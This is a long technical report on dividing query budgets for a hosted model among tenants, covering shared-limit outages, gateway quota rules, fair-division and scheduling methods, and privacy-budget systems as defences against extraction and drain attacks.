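### What makes the outage worse

Some services count refused requests. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that unsuccessful requests count towards its per-minute limits, so a program that keeps resending a request can keep itself locked out for longer. Counting refusals is a mistake in a query budget, because a refusal gives a copier nothing to train on. It makes some sense for a limit that protects servers, since handling a refusal takes a little work.

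Counting refused requests against a shared budget can prolong an outage after its cause is gone. Suppose the ceiling is 5,000 requests in any rolling 24-hour period, including refusals, and a stolen key has just used it up. The owner revokes the key. Over the next day, the service refuses the 3,800 requests that the other 19 hospitals send, but the count then falls below 5,000 and service returns. If the hospitals' software retries each refused request once, they send 7,600 requests a day, so the count never falls below the ceiling and they remain locked out indefinitely.

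The remedy is to count only the queries that the model answers. Acteon, a system that sends messages through services such as Slack and email, does something similar. According to its documentation, *Tenant Quotas*, when any quota blocks a message, Acteon undoes every addition it made to its counters for that message.

Automatic retries are common, and programs often cannot tell which refusals are temporary. OpenAI's software libraries retry eligible rate-limit errors by default. OpenAI also uses the same error code, 429, for a brief rate limit and an exhausted spending allowance, although retrying does not fix the latter. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar arrangement, in which an organisation that reaches its monthly spending cap must wait until the first of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. The refusal omits the usual instruction on how long to wait, and a program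 that checks only the error code could keep retrying for weeks.

Engineers often configure a second model as a fallback for when the first rejects a request. This doesn't help if both draw on the same exhausted allowance, as some models in the same family do. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives an example in which calls to any model on a shared list count towards one limit of 3.5 million tokens a minute.

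If the second model has its own shared total, fallback can spread the outage. Suppose it also has a daily ceiling of 5,000 queries and its own customers. The 19 refused hospitals would send it 3,800 queries a day, leaving 1,200 for those customers. If the program that used up the first budget also falls back, it will use up the second in another 8 minutes 20 seconds.

Finally, the problem is worse when a whole company shares one allowance. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits for each organisation, so one company can't use up another's allowance, but every team within a company may depend on the same one. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a spending cap of $500 a month. If a test script spends all of it on the third of the month, the company's live product stops too.

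Companies can set lower limits for parts of the organisation, but these don't necessarily protect the other parts. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace, a subdivision of its account, to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. But if three workspaces each have a limit of 30,000, two busy ones can use all 40,000 and leave the third with nothing, even though it is far below its own limit. Anthropic states that its limits are maximums, not guaranteed minimums. A limit on each key also helps, because it stops a runaway script or a thief before either uses up the whole company's allowance. OpenAI offers a monthly spending limit for individual keys.

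### A tenant bucket that does not isolate

Whether separate counters solve the problem depends on how the software combines them. Envoy AI Gateway, a program that routes customers' requests to models, is a good example because its rule for combining counters is precisely documented.

Envoy AI Gateway's *Quota Policy* describes token allowances as buckets. The default bucket applies to all traffic for a model, and an operator can add a bucket for a tenant. In Shared mode, the only one available, the gateway counts each request from that tenant against both buckets and refuses it only if both are empty.

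| Tenant's bucket | Default bucket | Gateway's response |
|---|---|---|
| Has quota | Has quota | Answer |
| Has quota | Empty | Answer |
| Empty | Has quota | Answer |
| Empty | Empty | Refuse |

Under the second row, a tenant with its own bucket is protected because other tenants cannot exhaust that bucket. Under the third row, the bucket does not cap the tenant's queries, because the tenant can keep querying as long as the default bucket has room.

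Tenants without their own bucket have no such protection. In the documentation's example, a premium tenant gets 50,000 tokens an hour, while the default bucket, described as a shared budget across all tenants, is set to 10,000. If the premium tenant starts first, its first 10,000 tokens empty the default bucket. It can then use another 40,000, still within its allowance, while the gateway refuses everyone who depends on the default. The small tenants can't shut out the premium tenant in the same way.

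An operator can instead give every tenant a bucket automatically, based on a tenant identifier in the request. If each bucket allowed 5,000 tokens an hour, all 20 tenants would have a share that nobody else could use, but the default bucket would no longer limit the total. One tenant could use 10,000 tokens before the default bucket emptied, and the other 19 could still use 5,000 each from their own buckets. That adds up to 105,000 tokens in an hour against a default limit of 10,000, which may be acceptable for managing costs but defeats a limit meant to prevent extraction.

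Requiring each query to fit within both a personal limit and the shared total would restore the cap on total queries, but it would also make the drain attack possible again. If each of the 20 hospitals had a personal limit of 90,000 queries under a shared total of 900,000, ten of them could use up the total without exceeding their own limits, leaving none for the other ten. Personal limits isolate the hospitals from one another only if they add up to no more than the total, so that each limit is a guaranteed share.

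The documentation is not entirely consistent. One summary refers to charging the default bucket or a matching tenant bucket, as if only one applied, and a passage on the Envoy AI Gateway reference page seems to make exceeding a tenant's quota sufficient for refusal. But both documents give the same rule where they define Shared mode, so that rule is the more reliable reading. An operator should still test all four rows of the table before depending on them.

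The developers plan an exclusive mode, in which the gateway would deduct tokens from a tenant's bucket or the default bucket, but not both. The premium tenant in the example would then not use the other tenants' 10,000 tokens, and the hourly total could not exceed 60,000, apart from any overshoot. Some overshoot is likely, because the gateway calculates how many tokens to deduct for a request only after completing it, and several requests may be in progress when a bucket runs out. Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)*, which documents another component, shows how such a division might look, with one bucket for production traffic, one for staging (trial versions of software) and one for all other requests.

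Even with exclusive buckets, the gateway would not be a sufficient defence against extraction. Its longest window is one day, so the owner would need a separate counter for a lifetime budget. The buckets also depend on the gateway receiving the tenant's identity. Alauda's *Configuring Token Quotas*, a guide to the same gateway on a commercial platform, warns that without an identity header the per-user quota becomes a single counter for all callers. An operator can therefore create a shared total by accident and may not notice until a caller uses it up.

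### What security guidance says about the two risks

Security guidance often recommends limits against extraction and denial of service together. The best-known example is *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks. It covers attacks that disrupt a service, run up its costs or copy its model, and attributes them all to applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use. Two of its seven examples are forms of extraction through queries, and most of the others concern overload or cost.

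This grouping obscures the fact that a limit against one attack can cause another, though it makes some sense because an application with no limits is exposed to all these attacks. OWASP recommends rate limits and user quotas on what "a single source entity" can request, which avoids a shared counter but does little against an attacker with many accounts. It also recommends managing resources so that no single user consumes too much, and designing the system to keep working partially under heavy load. These two recommendations come closest to addressing a drained budget, but a service that has exhausted its budget may be under no load at all. OWASP's 15 recommendations don't include a warning that a limit can itself deny service.

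OWASP published a new edition of its list of LLM risks on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Citadelo reports that the new advice adds token-based cost controls, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop agents from looping or calling themselves too many times. Citadelo does not mention that a hard spending cap shared by several customers has the same weakness as a shared query budget. A different OWASP guide, *2. Input threats*, lists model exfiltration and resource exhaustion as separate threats, which makes it easier for a reviewer to ask how a defence against the first affects the second.

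Researchers who study availability also recommend budgets. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) calls an enforced budget the most direct defence against requests that make a model produce extremely long outputs. It distinguishes an enforced cap from an instruction to be brief, which the model may not follow and a malicious user can remove. A cap on the length of each answer is fairly safe for other customers because one person reaching it takes nothing from anyone else, but when customers share a budget, one person's use leaves less for the rest.

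### Why an owner might still want a shared total

Despite all this, a shared total caps what a coalition can collect however many accounts it has, which limits on individual accounts cannot do. If the service gives out no more than 900,000 answers, no coalition can collect more than that. The owner does not have to discover who controls which account. An error in identifying customers may divide the queries unfairly, but it cannot raise the total.

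Individual limits achieve this only if the owner also limits the number of accounts. If each account gets 45,000 queries for the life of the model, 23 accounts could together pass one million. The owner could refuse to open more than 20 accounts, but their limits would then amount to a shared total of 900,000 queries.

A shared total also allows for growth without anyone having to predict which hospitals will grow. If every hospital grew by 10%, they would send 792,000 queries in total, which the shared budget would cover but fixed allowances of 36,000 each would not.

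These advantages apply only where ordinary demand is below Q*, so they do not apply to the public service in Example B. For the hospitals, a shared total is worth keeping as an outer limit, as long as the owner reserves enough of it for each hospital.

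## Divide the total among tenants

A guaranteed share is useful only if the owner can honour all the shares at once while keeping their sum below Q*. The 20 hospitals in Example A together normally need less than Q*, so the model's owner can choose among several ways of dividing the total. The 2,000 tenants in Example B need far more than Q*, so the model's owner has to relax bounded extraction, isolation or normal service before dividing the total.

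### What to give up when the total is too small

The owner of Example B could cut normal service by dividing the total equally, but each tenant would then get at most 499 queries for the whole 180 days, fewer than the 500 a tenant normally sends in one day. The owner could instead serve 11 tenants in full and turn away the other 1,989, which might suit a company that cares more about preventing copying than about sales.

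Giving up isolation can help an owner who can't predict which tenants will need the queries, though it doesn't help in Example B. Suppose each of the 20 hospitals might need up to 60,000 queries over the model's life, but the owner is confident that together they won't need more than 800,000. Guaranteeing 60,000 to each would commit 1.2 million queries, more than Q*. A shared budget of 800,000 would be enough for all of them, but any one hospital could use it up.

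The remaining option is to guard only against smaller coalitions. If each tenant gets g queries, withstanding any k tenants who pool their answers requires k × g to stay below Q*. With the normal 90,000 queries per tenant in Example B, k can be at most 11. To withstand 100 tenants, the owner would have to cut every share below 10,000, which is less than 20 days of normal use. Most public services will have to accept a small k, since hardly anyone would pay for 499 queries.

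### Equal shares, weighted shares and first come, first served

The simplest division gives everyone the same amount. With a ceiling of 900,000, each of the 20 hospitals gets 45,000 queries. This favours light users. A hospital that sends only 20,000 holds 25,000 that nobody else can use, while one that grows by 30%, from 36,000 to 46,800, runs out. An attacker can gain by registering a hospital twice. If the owner divides the same total among 21 accounts, each gets 42,857, and the hospital with two accounts gets 85,714.

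The owner could weight the shares by payment, so that each hospital gets the total multiplied by its weight and divided by the sum of all the weights. If one hospital has a weight of six and the other 19 each have a weight of one, the first gets 216,000 queries and the others get 36,000 each, exactly their normal demand. Capacity goes unused when a customer buys more than it needs. A customer gains nothing by splitting its account if weights are exactly proportional to payment, because two half payments buy two half shares. However, the rule favours anyone with money, including a well-funded copier.

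Weighting by past use encourages customers to waste queries, though it looks more neutral. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a presentation by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues on sharing computer clusters, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Users responded by running loops that did nothing. Under a query budget, the same rule would give a new hospital too few queries and give a customer who is copying the model a larger share for every query already sent.

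First come, first served allocation needs no shares. It leaves no query unused while anyone wants one, but it favours whoever asks earliest and fastest. That makes the drain attack possible and gives honest hospitals a reason to rush. A hospital that expects the budget to run out in May is better off processing its archive in January, which makes the budget run out sooner for everyone.

### Guaranteed shares with a common reserve

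A better design for the hospitals combines private shares with a smaller common pool. The owner guarantees each of the 20 hospitals its normal 36,000 queries and puts the remaining 180,000 in the pool.

When a query arrives, the service checks the hospital's own counter. If the count is below 36,000, the service answers and adds one to the count. Otherwise it checks the reserve's counter and answers if that count is below 180,000. It refuses only when both allowances are used up. Each answer counts against only one allowance, so a hospital using its own share doesn't reduce the reserve.

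| Hospitals pooling their answers | Most they can collect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 216,000 |
| 5 | 360,000 |
| 10 | 540,000 |
| 20 | 900,000 |

Even if all 20 hospitals collude, they stay 100,000 queries below Q*. A single hospital can drain the reserve, but it can't use the other hospitals' 684,000 guaranteed queries. Draining the reserve harms hospitals that have grown, because they run out of queries before the 180 days are over. The design wastes capacity when one hospital leaves part of its share unused while another needs more than the reserve can supply.

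The reserve also weakens the protection against coalitions, because any coalition can take all of it. Suppose the owner doubts the estimate of Q* and wants to keep coalitions below 500,000 answers. Guaranteed shares alone would keep any 13 hospitals below that figure, but with the reserve, nine can exceed it.

A limit on how much each hospital may draw from the reserve helps against a lone attacker. If the limit is 36,000, one hospital can collect 72,000 answers instead of 216,000. A thief with one stolen key can't empty the reserve, though five hospitals acting together still can. A hospital must also ask the owner before it can more than double its normal use.

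Systems that ration a privacy budget face a similar choice. *Big Bird* relies on its global budget to protect privacy and uses separate budgets only to keep the service useful.

The guarantee must also hold in every system that handles the query. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) examines gateways, programs that pass many tenants' requests on to model providers. A tenant can stay within its own allowance and still exhaust a quota that the gateway holds with a provider. After the provider refuses some requests, the gateway stops sending traffic to that copy of the model for a set time, which can outlast the shortage. If the quota recovers after 20 seconds and the pause lasts 60, other tenants lose 40 seconds of available service. An owner who promises 36,000 queries must therefore have enough quota from every supplier to honour all the promises, and keep one tenant's failures from suspending service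 to the rest.

### Max-min division of the reserve

If hospitals draw on the reserve as they need it, the fastest one gets the most. The owner could instead ask them how many extra queries they need and divide the reserve by max-min fairness. Under this rule, the owner can't give one hospital more queries without taking some from another that has the same number or fewer.

Suppose four hospitals ask for 20,000, 50,000, 90,000 and 120,000 extra queries, or 280,000 in total. Dividing the reserve of 180,000 equally would give each 45,000. The first hospital asked for only 20,000, so it gets that, which leaves 160,000 for the other three, or 53,333 each. The second asked for only 50,000, so it also gets its full request. The last two split the remaining 110,000 and get 55,000 each.

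| Extra queries requested | Four fixed equal parts | In proportion to requests | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 12,857 | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 32,143 | 50,000 |
| 90,000 | 45,000 | 57,857 | 55,000 |
| 120,000 | 45,000 | 77,143 | 55,000 |
| Left unused | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |

Max-min fairness favours small claimants and leaves nothing unused while anybody wants more. It also removes the usual reason to exaggerate. If the largest claimant asked for 240,000 instead of 120,000, a proportional division would raise its award from 77,143 to 108,000, but max-min would still give it 55,000. Ghodsi and colleagues call this strategy-proofness, meaning that users gain nothing by asking for more than they need.

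That guarantee assumes that users gain nothing from queries beyond what they need. This is true of a hospital that needs 20,000 extra queries and is offered 55,000, but a copier can use every answer it gets, so it will always ask for the maximum. Max-min fairness holds the copier to the same level as the other large claimants without identifying it.

Economists study the same problem as the division of a bankrupt estate, and they call max-min fairness "constrained equal awards". *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts an earlier result about claims that cost nothing to make. If all claimants face the same upper limit and claim strategically, a wide class of rules gives each of them an equal share or the limit, whichever is smaller. An owner who accepts every request at face value should therefore expect something close to equal shares.

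The owner could ask for evidence, such as a hospital's scan records, and penalise false claims. Zumer and colleagues show that proportional division and constrained equal awards guarantee truthful claims only if honest proof is free and a false claim costs at least as much per unit as the unit is worth. They recommend a different rule that tolerates some cost of proof. It would give each of the four hospitals either a quarter of its request or its request minus a common deduction, whichever is larger. The awards would be 5,000, 21,667, 61,667 and 91,667. This rule limits extraction poorly because it gives the most to the largest claimant, who could be the copier.

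### One claimant with two accounts

Max-min fairness resists exaggerated requests but not extra accounts. Suppose the hospital that wants 120,000 queries splits into two accounts that each ask for 60,000. The requests still add up to 280,000, but they now come from five claimants. The smallest gets its 20,000, and the other four get 40,000 each. The hospital's total therefore rises from 55,000 to 80,000. Of the extra 25,000 queries, 10,000 come from the claimant who wanted 50,000 and 15,000 from the one who wanted 90,000.

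The division becomes less fair when one hospital opens more accounts. If it opens six and each asks for 20,000 queries, there are nine claimants and each gets 20,000, so that hospital receives all 120,000 it wanted. The two honest hospitals that needed more than 20,000 get only 20,000 each, the same as the smallest claimant.

Proportional division does not have this weakness, because two requests for 60,000 queries together receive the same 77,143 as one request for 120,000. Zumer and colleagues credit the economist Barry O'Neill with proving in 1982 that, given a few basic fairness conditions, only the proportional rule ensures that claimants gain nothing by splitting or merging claims. But it rewards customers who exaggerate their needs. An owner who can verify how many queries each customer needs, but not who controls the accounts, should therefore divide the reserve proportionally. An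 owner who knows the customers but can't verify their needs should use max-min fairness. The owner of the diagnostic model has contracts with 20 known hospitals, so max-min fairness is the better fit. For a public service, the choice depends partly on how much an extra account costs an attacker.

Splitting an account changes who gets the reserve but can't enlarge it. The total can grow only if the owner gives each new account a guaranteed share without taking it from somewhere else. If the owner takes each new tenant's 36,000 from the reserve, five new tenants use it up.

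### Dividing the reserve over time

To divide the reserve once, the owner would have to collect all the requests at the start. Hospitals can't forecast their needs that well, so the owner might instead divide 30,000 queries each month. But a division that is fair every month can be unfair over the year. The 2021 paper *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* warns that max-min fairness applied moment by moment doesn't account for what users received before.

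*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three agents each contribute one unit to a pool in each of three rounds. Two of them want two units every round. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the last. Each agent wants six units in total, but dividing each round by max-min fairness gives the first two agents four units each and the third only one, because the third gets no credit for the units it left to the others in the first two rounds.

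The owner could give priority to whoever has received least so far. In the example, all three units in the last round would go to the agent that had waited, and each agent would finish with three. Zahedi and Freeman show that this rule, max-min fairness on running totals, can reward agents for misreporting their needs and can leave an agent worse off than if it had kept its own units. The hospitals don't face the second risk, because their guaranteed shares are outside the reserve and an unused query from January is still available in June. The incentive to misreport is harder to remove. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that ignores the agents' identities can remove it while also repaying lenders, as the paper defines repayment, and leaving no useful unit idle.

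### Tenants that need different things

A language-model service may have to divide both total answers and total output tokens among its tenants, since a copier can easily get around a cap on only one of them. Dividing each total separately ignores that tenants need answers and tokens in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A tenant's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. The rule applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares.

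Ghodsi and colleagues illustrate it with a cluster of 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so memory is the dominant resource. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so processors are. If they run x and y tasks, equal dominant shares require

4x / 18 = 3y / 9.

The processors limit the total to x + 3y = 9, which gives x = 3 and y = 2. User 1 gets 12 of the 18 gigabytes and user 2 gets 6 of the 9 processors, so each gets two thirds of the resource it needs most.

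The same calculation works for a query budget. Suppose an owner allows 900,000 answers and 90 million output tokens, and has two tenants. One sorts messages and needs 20 tokens per answer, while the other writes reports and needs 400. If each tenant got half of both budgets, the sorter could receive 450,000 answers and the writer 112,500. Dominant resource fairness gives the sorter 720,000 answers and 14.4 million tokens, and the writer 180,000 answers and 72 million tokens. Each tenant receives 60% more answers, and the totals stay within both budgets.

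But each tenant now receives 80% of one of the budgets, so a single copier can collect far more than under the equal division. The method suits sharing processors better than limiting extraction, because it gives tenants more when their needs differ, regardless of what they could learn. A copier can also change its mix of answers and tokens to suit the limits. Ghodsi and colleagues report that when a cloud provider set separate quotas for two kinds of task, users who found one quota too low ran those tasks under the other. Extra accounts also help a copier, as they do under ordinary max-min fairness, because each account gets its own dominant share.

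### Why fair speed does not limit the total

Software that serves language models often has a fair scheduler, and an owner might hope that this already keeps any tenant from taking too much. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed one called the Virtual Token Counter in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. It counts each client's input and output tokens, usually weighting output more heavily. When the processor has room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting client with the lowest count. When a client returns after being away, the scheduler raises its count to at least the lowest among the clients already waiting, so that no client can save up priority.

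Sheng and colleagues prove that two clients who always have requests waiting receive nearly equal service. The difference is at most twice the weighted size of the longest permitted input or twice the weighted number of output tokens that fit in one batch, whichever is larger. If a batch holds 10,000 tokens and output has a weight of 2, the batch amount is 20,000 weighted tokens, which allows a gap of 40,000 weighted tokens, or 20,000 output tokens. The gap stays within that limit however long the clients compete, but the total number of tokens each client receives can grow without limit.

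Later schedulers measure service differently. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores for each client, one based on tokens and waiting time and the other on how well its requests use the processor. The researchers report up to 60% less time to the first token than with the Virtual Token Counter. The token score would make a poor query budget because it gives slow requests less weight. At the researchers' setting, a request that takes ten seconds from submission to completion counts for half as much as its tokens alone would.

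*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) instead limits delay. Its scheduler, FairInference, estimates when each token would arrive if the client had its own equal share of the machine, and tries to deliver it no more than δ seconds later. Bali and colleagues tested it with seven clients replaying real chatbot conversations and an eighth that kept requesting very long answers. The table shows the 99th-percentile wait for the first token across the ordinary clients' requests.

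| System | Wait for ordinary clients | Output tokens per second for the heavy client |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory partition | 0.83 s | 109 |
| FairInference, δ = 1 s | 1.15 s | 595 |
| FairInference, δ = 5 s | 1.36 s | 938 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 171 s | 1,022 |
| No fair scheduler | 512 s | 1,398 |

The researchers ran the rival systems themselves, on a single processor and with a small model, so the exact gaps may not carry over to a large service. FairInference protected the ordinary clients almost as well as the fixed partition did, while the heavy client received more than five times as many tokens. That is a good result for a scheduler, because unused capacity is lost, but it also lets the heavy client collect answers for extraction faster. At 595 tokens a second, that client could collect about 100,000 answers of 500 tokens every day and reach one million on the tenth day, compared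 with 54 days under the fixed partition.

A scheduler divides capacity among the clients who are sending queries now, so a client's total grows for as long as it keeps sending them. Briscoe raised this objection to fair internet speeds in *Flow Rate Fairness*, long before language models. He imagines a refugee camp where each loaf of bread is shared equally among the people in the queue. Someone who joins every queue gets more bread in total than people who come once, even though each loaf is divided equally. He argues that a fair system has to keep a history for each person or organisation, because anyone can gain from an equal division of speed by opening more connections and keeping them open longer.

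Lending unused capacity is also riskier under a lifetime query budget than under a rate limit. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, describes a system that guarantees some tenants a rate of tokens per second and lets others borrow idle capacity. In an overload test, it kept nearly all responses to the guaranteed tenants under 1.2 seconds, compared with more than 19 seconds without it. Borrowing is safe there because the capacity is available again as soon as the borrower's request ends. A hospital that lends 10,000 queries from a lifetime budget can't get them back, since the borrower already has the answers. The model's owner should therefore lend only queries that a hospital can no longer use, such as those left when its contract ends.

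## Learn from privacy systems that ration a shared budget

Nobody can take back a published statistic about confidential data or an answer from a model. Privacy researchers have therefore designed systems that divide a one-time allowance among many users, some of whom may secretly cooperate or try to exhaust it.

### How privacy losses add up

*Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two answers that are harmless separately but reveal someone's salary when combined. The first is the average salary in a dataset, and the second is the average for everyone except person 1234. Anyone who has both averages and knows how many people are in the dataset can calculate what person 1234 earns.

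Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the answers. A method Q is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible answers,

P(Q(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Q(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much one record can affect the answer, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. After two such answers the limit is e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2, so the values of ε add up. The data owner sets a maximum for the sum, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when the sum reaches it. An analyst can use less of the budget on an answer by accepting more noise, and halving ε roughly doubles the noise.

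When several analysts query the same data, its owner faces the same conflict as a model's owner between capping total use and preventing one user from using up another's budget. Suppose 20 analysts share a privacy budget of 10. If each has a separate limit of 1, analysts who pool their answers could reach a total privacy loss of 20. Limits of 0.5 prevent that but waste the share of any analyst who asks nothing.

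### Releasing the budget gradually

Luo and colleagues built PrivateKube, which shares a privacy budget among programs that train machine-learning models on personal data. It extends Kubernetes, software that assigns computing jobs to machines, by treating privacy as a resource alongside processors and memory. Unlike a processor, which is free again when a job ends, a privacy budget can't be reused once it is spent. The researchers found that dominant resource fairness no longer guarantees max-min fairness when a scheduler applies it directly to a resource that can't be reused.

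PrivateKube splits incoming data into blocks, such as one day's emails, and gives each block its own budget ε_G. At any moment that budget has four parts:

ε_G = locked + unlocked + allocated + consumed.

The scheduler gradually moves budget from locked to unlocked. A training program submits a claim that names the blocks it needs and how much budget it requests from each. If the scheduler grants the claim, that budget becomes allocated, then consumed as the program uses it. Once a block's whole budget is consumed, PrivateKube removes the block.

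The scheduler treats each block as a separate resource and defines a program's dominant share as the largest fraction it requests of any block's budget. The program with the smallest dominant share goes first. The scheduler grants each request in full or not at all, because a program with too little budget may train a poor model.

For example, suppose Monday's and Tuesday's blocks each have a budget of 10, of which 3 is unlocked. Program A requests 1 from each block, B requests 3 from Monday's, and C requests 0.5 from Tuesday's. Their dominant shares are 10%, 30% and 5%, so the scheduler serves C first and A second. Monday's block then has only 2 unlocked, so B waits until the scheduler releases more. Without gradual release, a few large requests on the first morning could use up everything that later programs will need.

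Luo and colleagues tested the scheduler on small benchmarks and on models trained with Amazon reviews. It let more programs train than the schedulers they compared it with, though with a small delay. They also proved that misstating a program's needs can't help it. But PrivateKube relies on programmers to follow its rules and not read the data when the scheduler refuses their programs. This is reasonable within one company, but the owner of a public model can't trust its customers in the same way.

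### What analysts gain by sharing

*Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy* (Pujol, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sets three conditions for dividing a budget among analysts. The sharing incentive requires that every analyst get answers at least as accurate as they would get using their share of the budget alone. Non-interference requires that a new analyst who brings a share of the budget not make anyone else's answers worse. Adaptivity requires that the system adjust to the questions analysts ask.

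Sharing a privacy budget can help everyone because one answer can serve several people. Suppose two analysts each have half of a budget of ε = 1 and ask the same question. If the system answers them separately with ε = 0.5, each answer has twice as much noise as a single answer with ε = 1 that both can use.

A system that minimises only the overall error can still be unfair to one analyst. Suppose the first analyst's question feeds one report and the second analyst's feeds 27. Minimising the total squared error over all 28 reports gives a quarter of the budget to the first question and three quarters to the second. The first analyst then gets twice as much noise as they would with half the budget to themselves, which violates the sharing incentive. Pujol and colleagues show that existing systems for several analysts fail at least one of the three conditions. Their own algorithms provably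 meet all three and had low overall error in experiments.

Non-interference and the sharing incentive are close to what this report calls isolation and a guaranteed share. The gain from sharing is harder to reproduce with a model, because hospitals ask about different patients and one hospital's answer doesn't help another. Hospitals benefit from sharing only when one needs queries that another doesn't need.

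### When analysts pool their answers

Designers of a system that isolates analysts also have to consider what the analysts can learn together. A coalition's privacy loss lies between the largest individual loss and the sum of all the losses. For example, if two analysts have losses of 1 and 2, their combined loss is at least 2 and at most 3.

*DProvDB* (2023), a system by Zhang and He, tracks each analyst's privacy loss separately and can allow some analysts more than others. It also caps the total loss in case all the analysts collude, and is designed to keep their combined loss as far below the sum of their individual losses as possible. According to *DProvDB*, giving each query a fresh portion of the budget can use it up quickly. The alternative is to answer from noisy summaries of the data, called views, each of which can serve many queries.

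A privacy system can limit collusion by reusing noisy answers, so that the noise is correlated across analysts. Suppose 16 analysts ask for the same count, and the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. If it generates new noise for each analyst, they can average their answers and reduce the standard deviation to 1. If it gives all 16 the same noisy answer, they learn nothing by comparing. The system can also add more noise to that answer before giving it to a less trusted analyst. Analysts who pool their versions then learn no more than they would from the most accurate one alone.

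A model that always gives the same answer to the same input already has this property, but that offers little protection from extraction. A copier can send different inputs from each account, and the coalition then collects the sum of what its accounts obtain.

*Big Bird* points out that *DProvDB* doesn't cover cases where the data and budgets depend on earlier results. Extraction often depends on earlier results, as when an attacker searches for a hidden cut-off.

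### A budget shared by hostile websites

*Big Bird* comes closest to the problem of a public query budget, because some of the parties sharing its budget may be trying to exhaust it. It was designed for Privacy-Preserving Attribution, a proposed web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to sales without tracking people across sites.

Under this standard, the browser keeps a private record of the ads it has shown. If the user later buys something, the seller's site can request a report linking the purchase to those ads. The browser encrypts the report, and a separate service sums many reports and adds noise before the seller sees the result. Publishers, which show the ads, and advertising firms, which place and measure them, also take part.

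Suppose a user sees two shoe ads on different sites in different weeks and then buys shoes for $60. The browser credits $30 to each ad and deducts from the budget for each week. In the paper's example, the requested ε is 0.5, but the report uses only 0.3 because the purchase is worth 60% of the report's maximum value. The browser deducts nothing for a week in which the user saw no relevant ad.

Each browser has a separate budget for each site and a larger global budget for all sites together, and it sets new budgets for each period's data. The site budgets limit a company that uses one domain but do little against a company with dozens, since domains are cheap to register. The global budget caps what a company can learn through all its domains, but it exposes honest sites to a drain attack, in which an attacker uses up the budget they share.

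*Big Bird* considers two kinds of opponent. An honest but curious site follows the technical rules and the terms of use, and learns as much as they allow. A hostile site ignores the terms and registers extra domains under false identities, called Sybils. Users trust their browser and the service that combines the reports, but they don't trust any site with information about their activity elsewhere.

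A hostile company might want to drain the global budget to improve its own measurements or to ruin a competitor's. If each site's budget is 1 and the global budget is 8, the company needs eight domains. When somebody visits its website, the site redirects the browser through all eight. Each domain records an ad for another one and requests the largest report it can. Within seconds, honest sites can no longer get useful reports about that person's activity in that period. In a subtler attack, the site redirects the browser only once per visit and drains the budget over about eight visits. Browsers can't easily block this second attack because redirects are too common to ban.

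### How the quotas work

*Big Bird* keeps both kinds of budget and adds three limits. One quota caps how much of the global budget anyone can use through one publisher's ads. Another caps how much can go to reports about purchases from one seller. The third limit caps how many new domains can create quotas after a single deliberate user action, such as a click. The researchers suggest allowing two or three.

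The browser's developers first decide what normal use looks like. Let N be the largest number of sellers that normally need reports about one browser in one period, M the number of publishers whose ads contribute, and n the number of sellers that draw on any one publisher's ads. If ε_site is the budget for a single site and r is an extra fraction for advertising firms' own measurements, the limits are

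seller quota = (1 + r) × ε_site,

publisher quota = n × (1 + r) × ε_site,

global budget = max(N, n × M) × (1 + r) × ε_site.

The researchers calculated these limits for data from Criteo, an advertising technology company, with ε_site = 1 and r = 0. Each seller's quota was therefore 1.

| Share of devices with normal use inside the limits | Publisher quota | Global budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
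| 95% | 4 | 8 |
| 99% | 6 | 18 |
| 100% | 14 | 98 |

The researchers chose limits that cover 95% of devices because covering the rest would raise the global budget more than twelvefold and make the privacy guarantee very weak. Similarly, a model owner who sizes every customer's query allowance for the busiest customer would weaken the protection against extraction.

Before it issues a report, the browser checks the site budget, the global budget, the seller's quota and the quota of every publisher whose ads contributed. It deducts from all of them only if all have room, and otherwise returns an empty report. Every deduction from the global budget therefore also counts against a seller's quota and at least one publisher's quota. A company that controls m publishers and k sellers can take at most

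min(m × publisher quota, k × seller quota).

With the 95% settings, it needs at least two publishers and eight sellers to drain a global budget of 8. If one user action can bring in only two new domains, those ten domains require five actions by the same user. For any number of actions U and a limit of q new domains per action, the most the company can take is

(1 + r) × ε_site × n / (n + 1) × q × U.

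This comes to 1.6 per action here. The proof in the paper's appendix also counts honest publishers that let the attacker's sellers use their ads, so the company doesn't have to own every domain involved.

These quotas don't guarantee each website a share of the browser's budget, because hundreds of thousands of sites could request one and the browser can't reserve something for each of them. The quotas can add up to more than the global budget, so honest sites have room only while the number of active sites stays near normal. The limit on new domains is essential because an attacker could otherwise create as many quotas as it liked.

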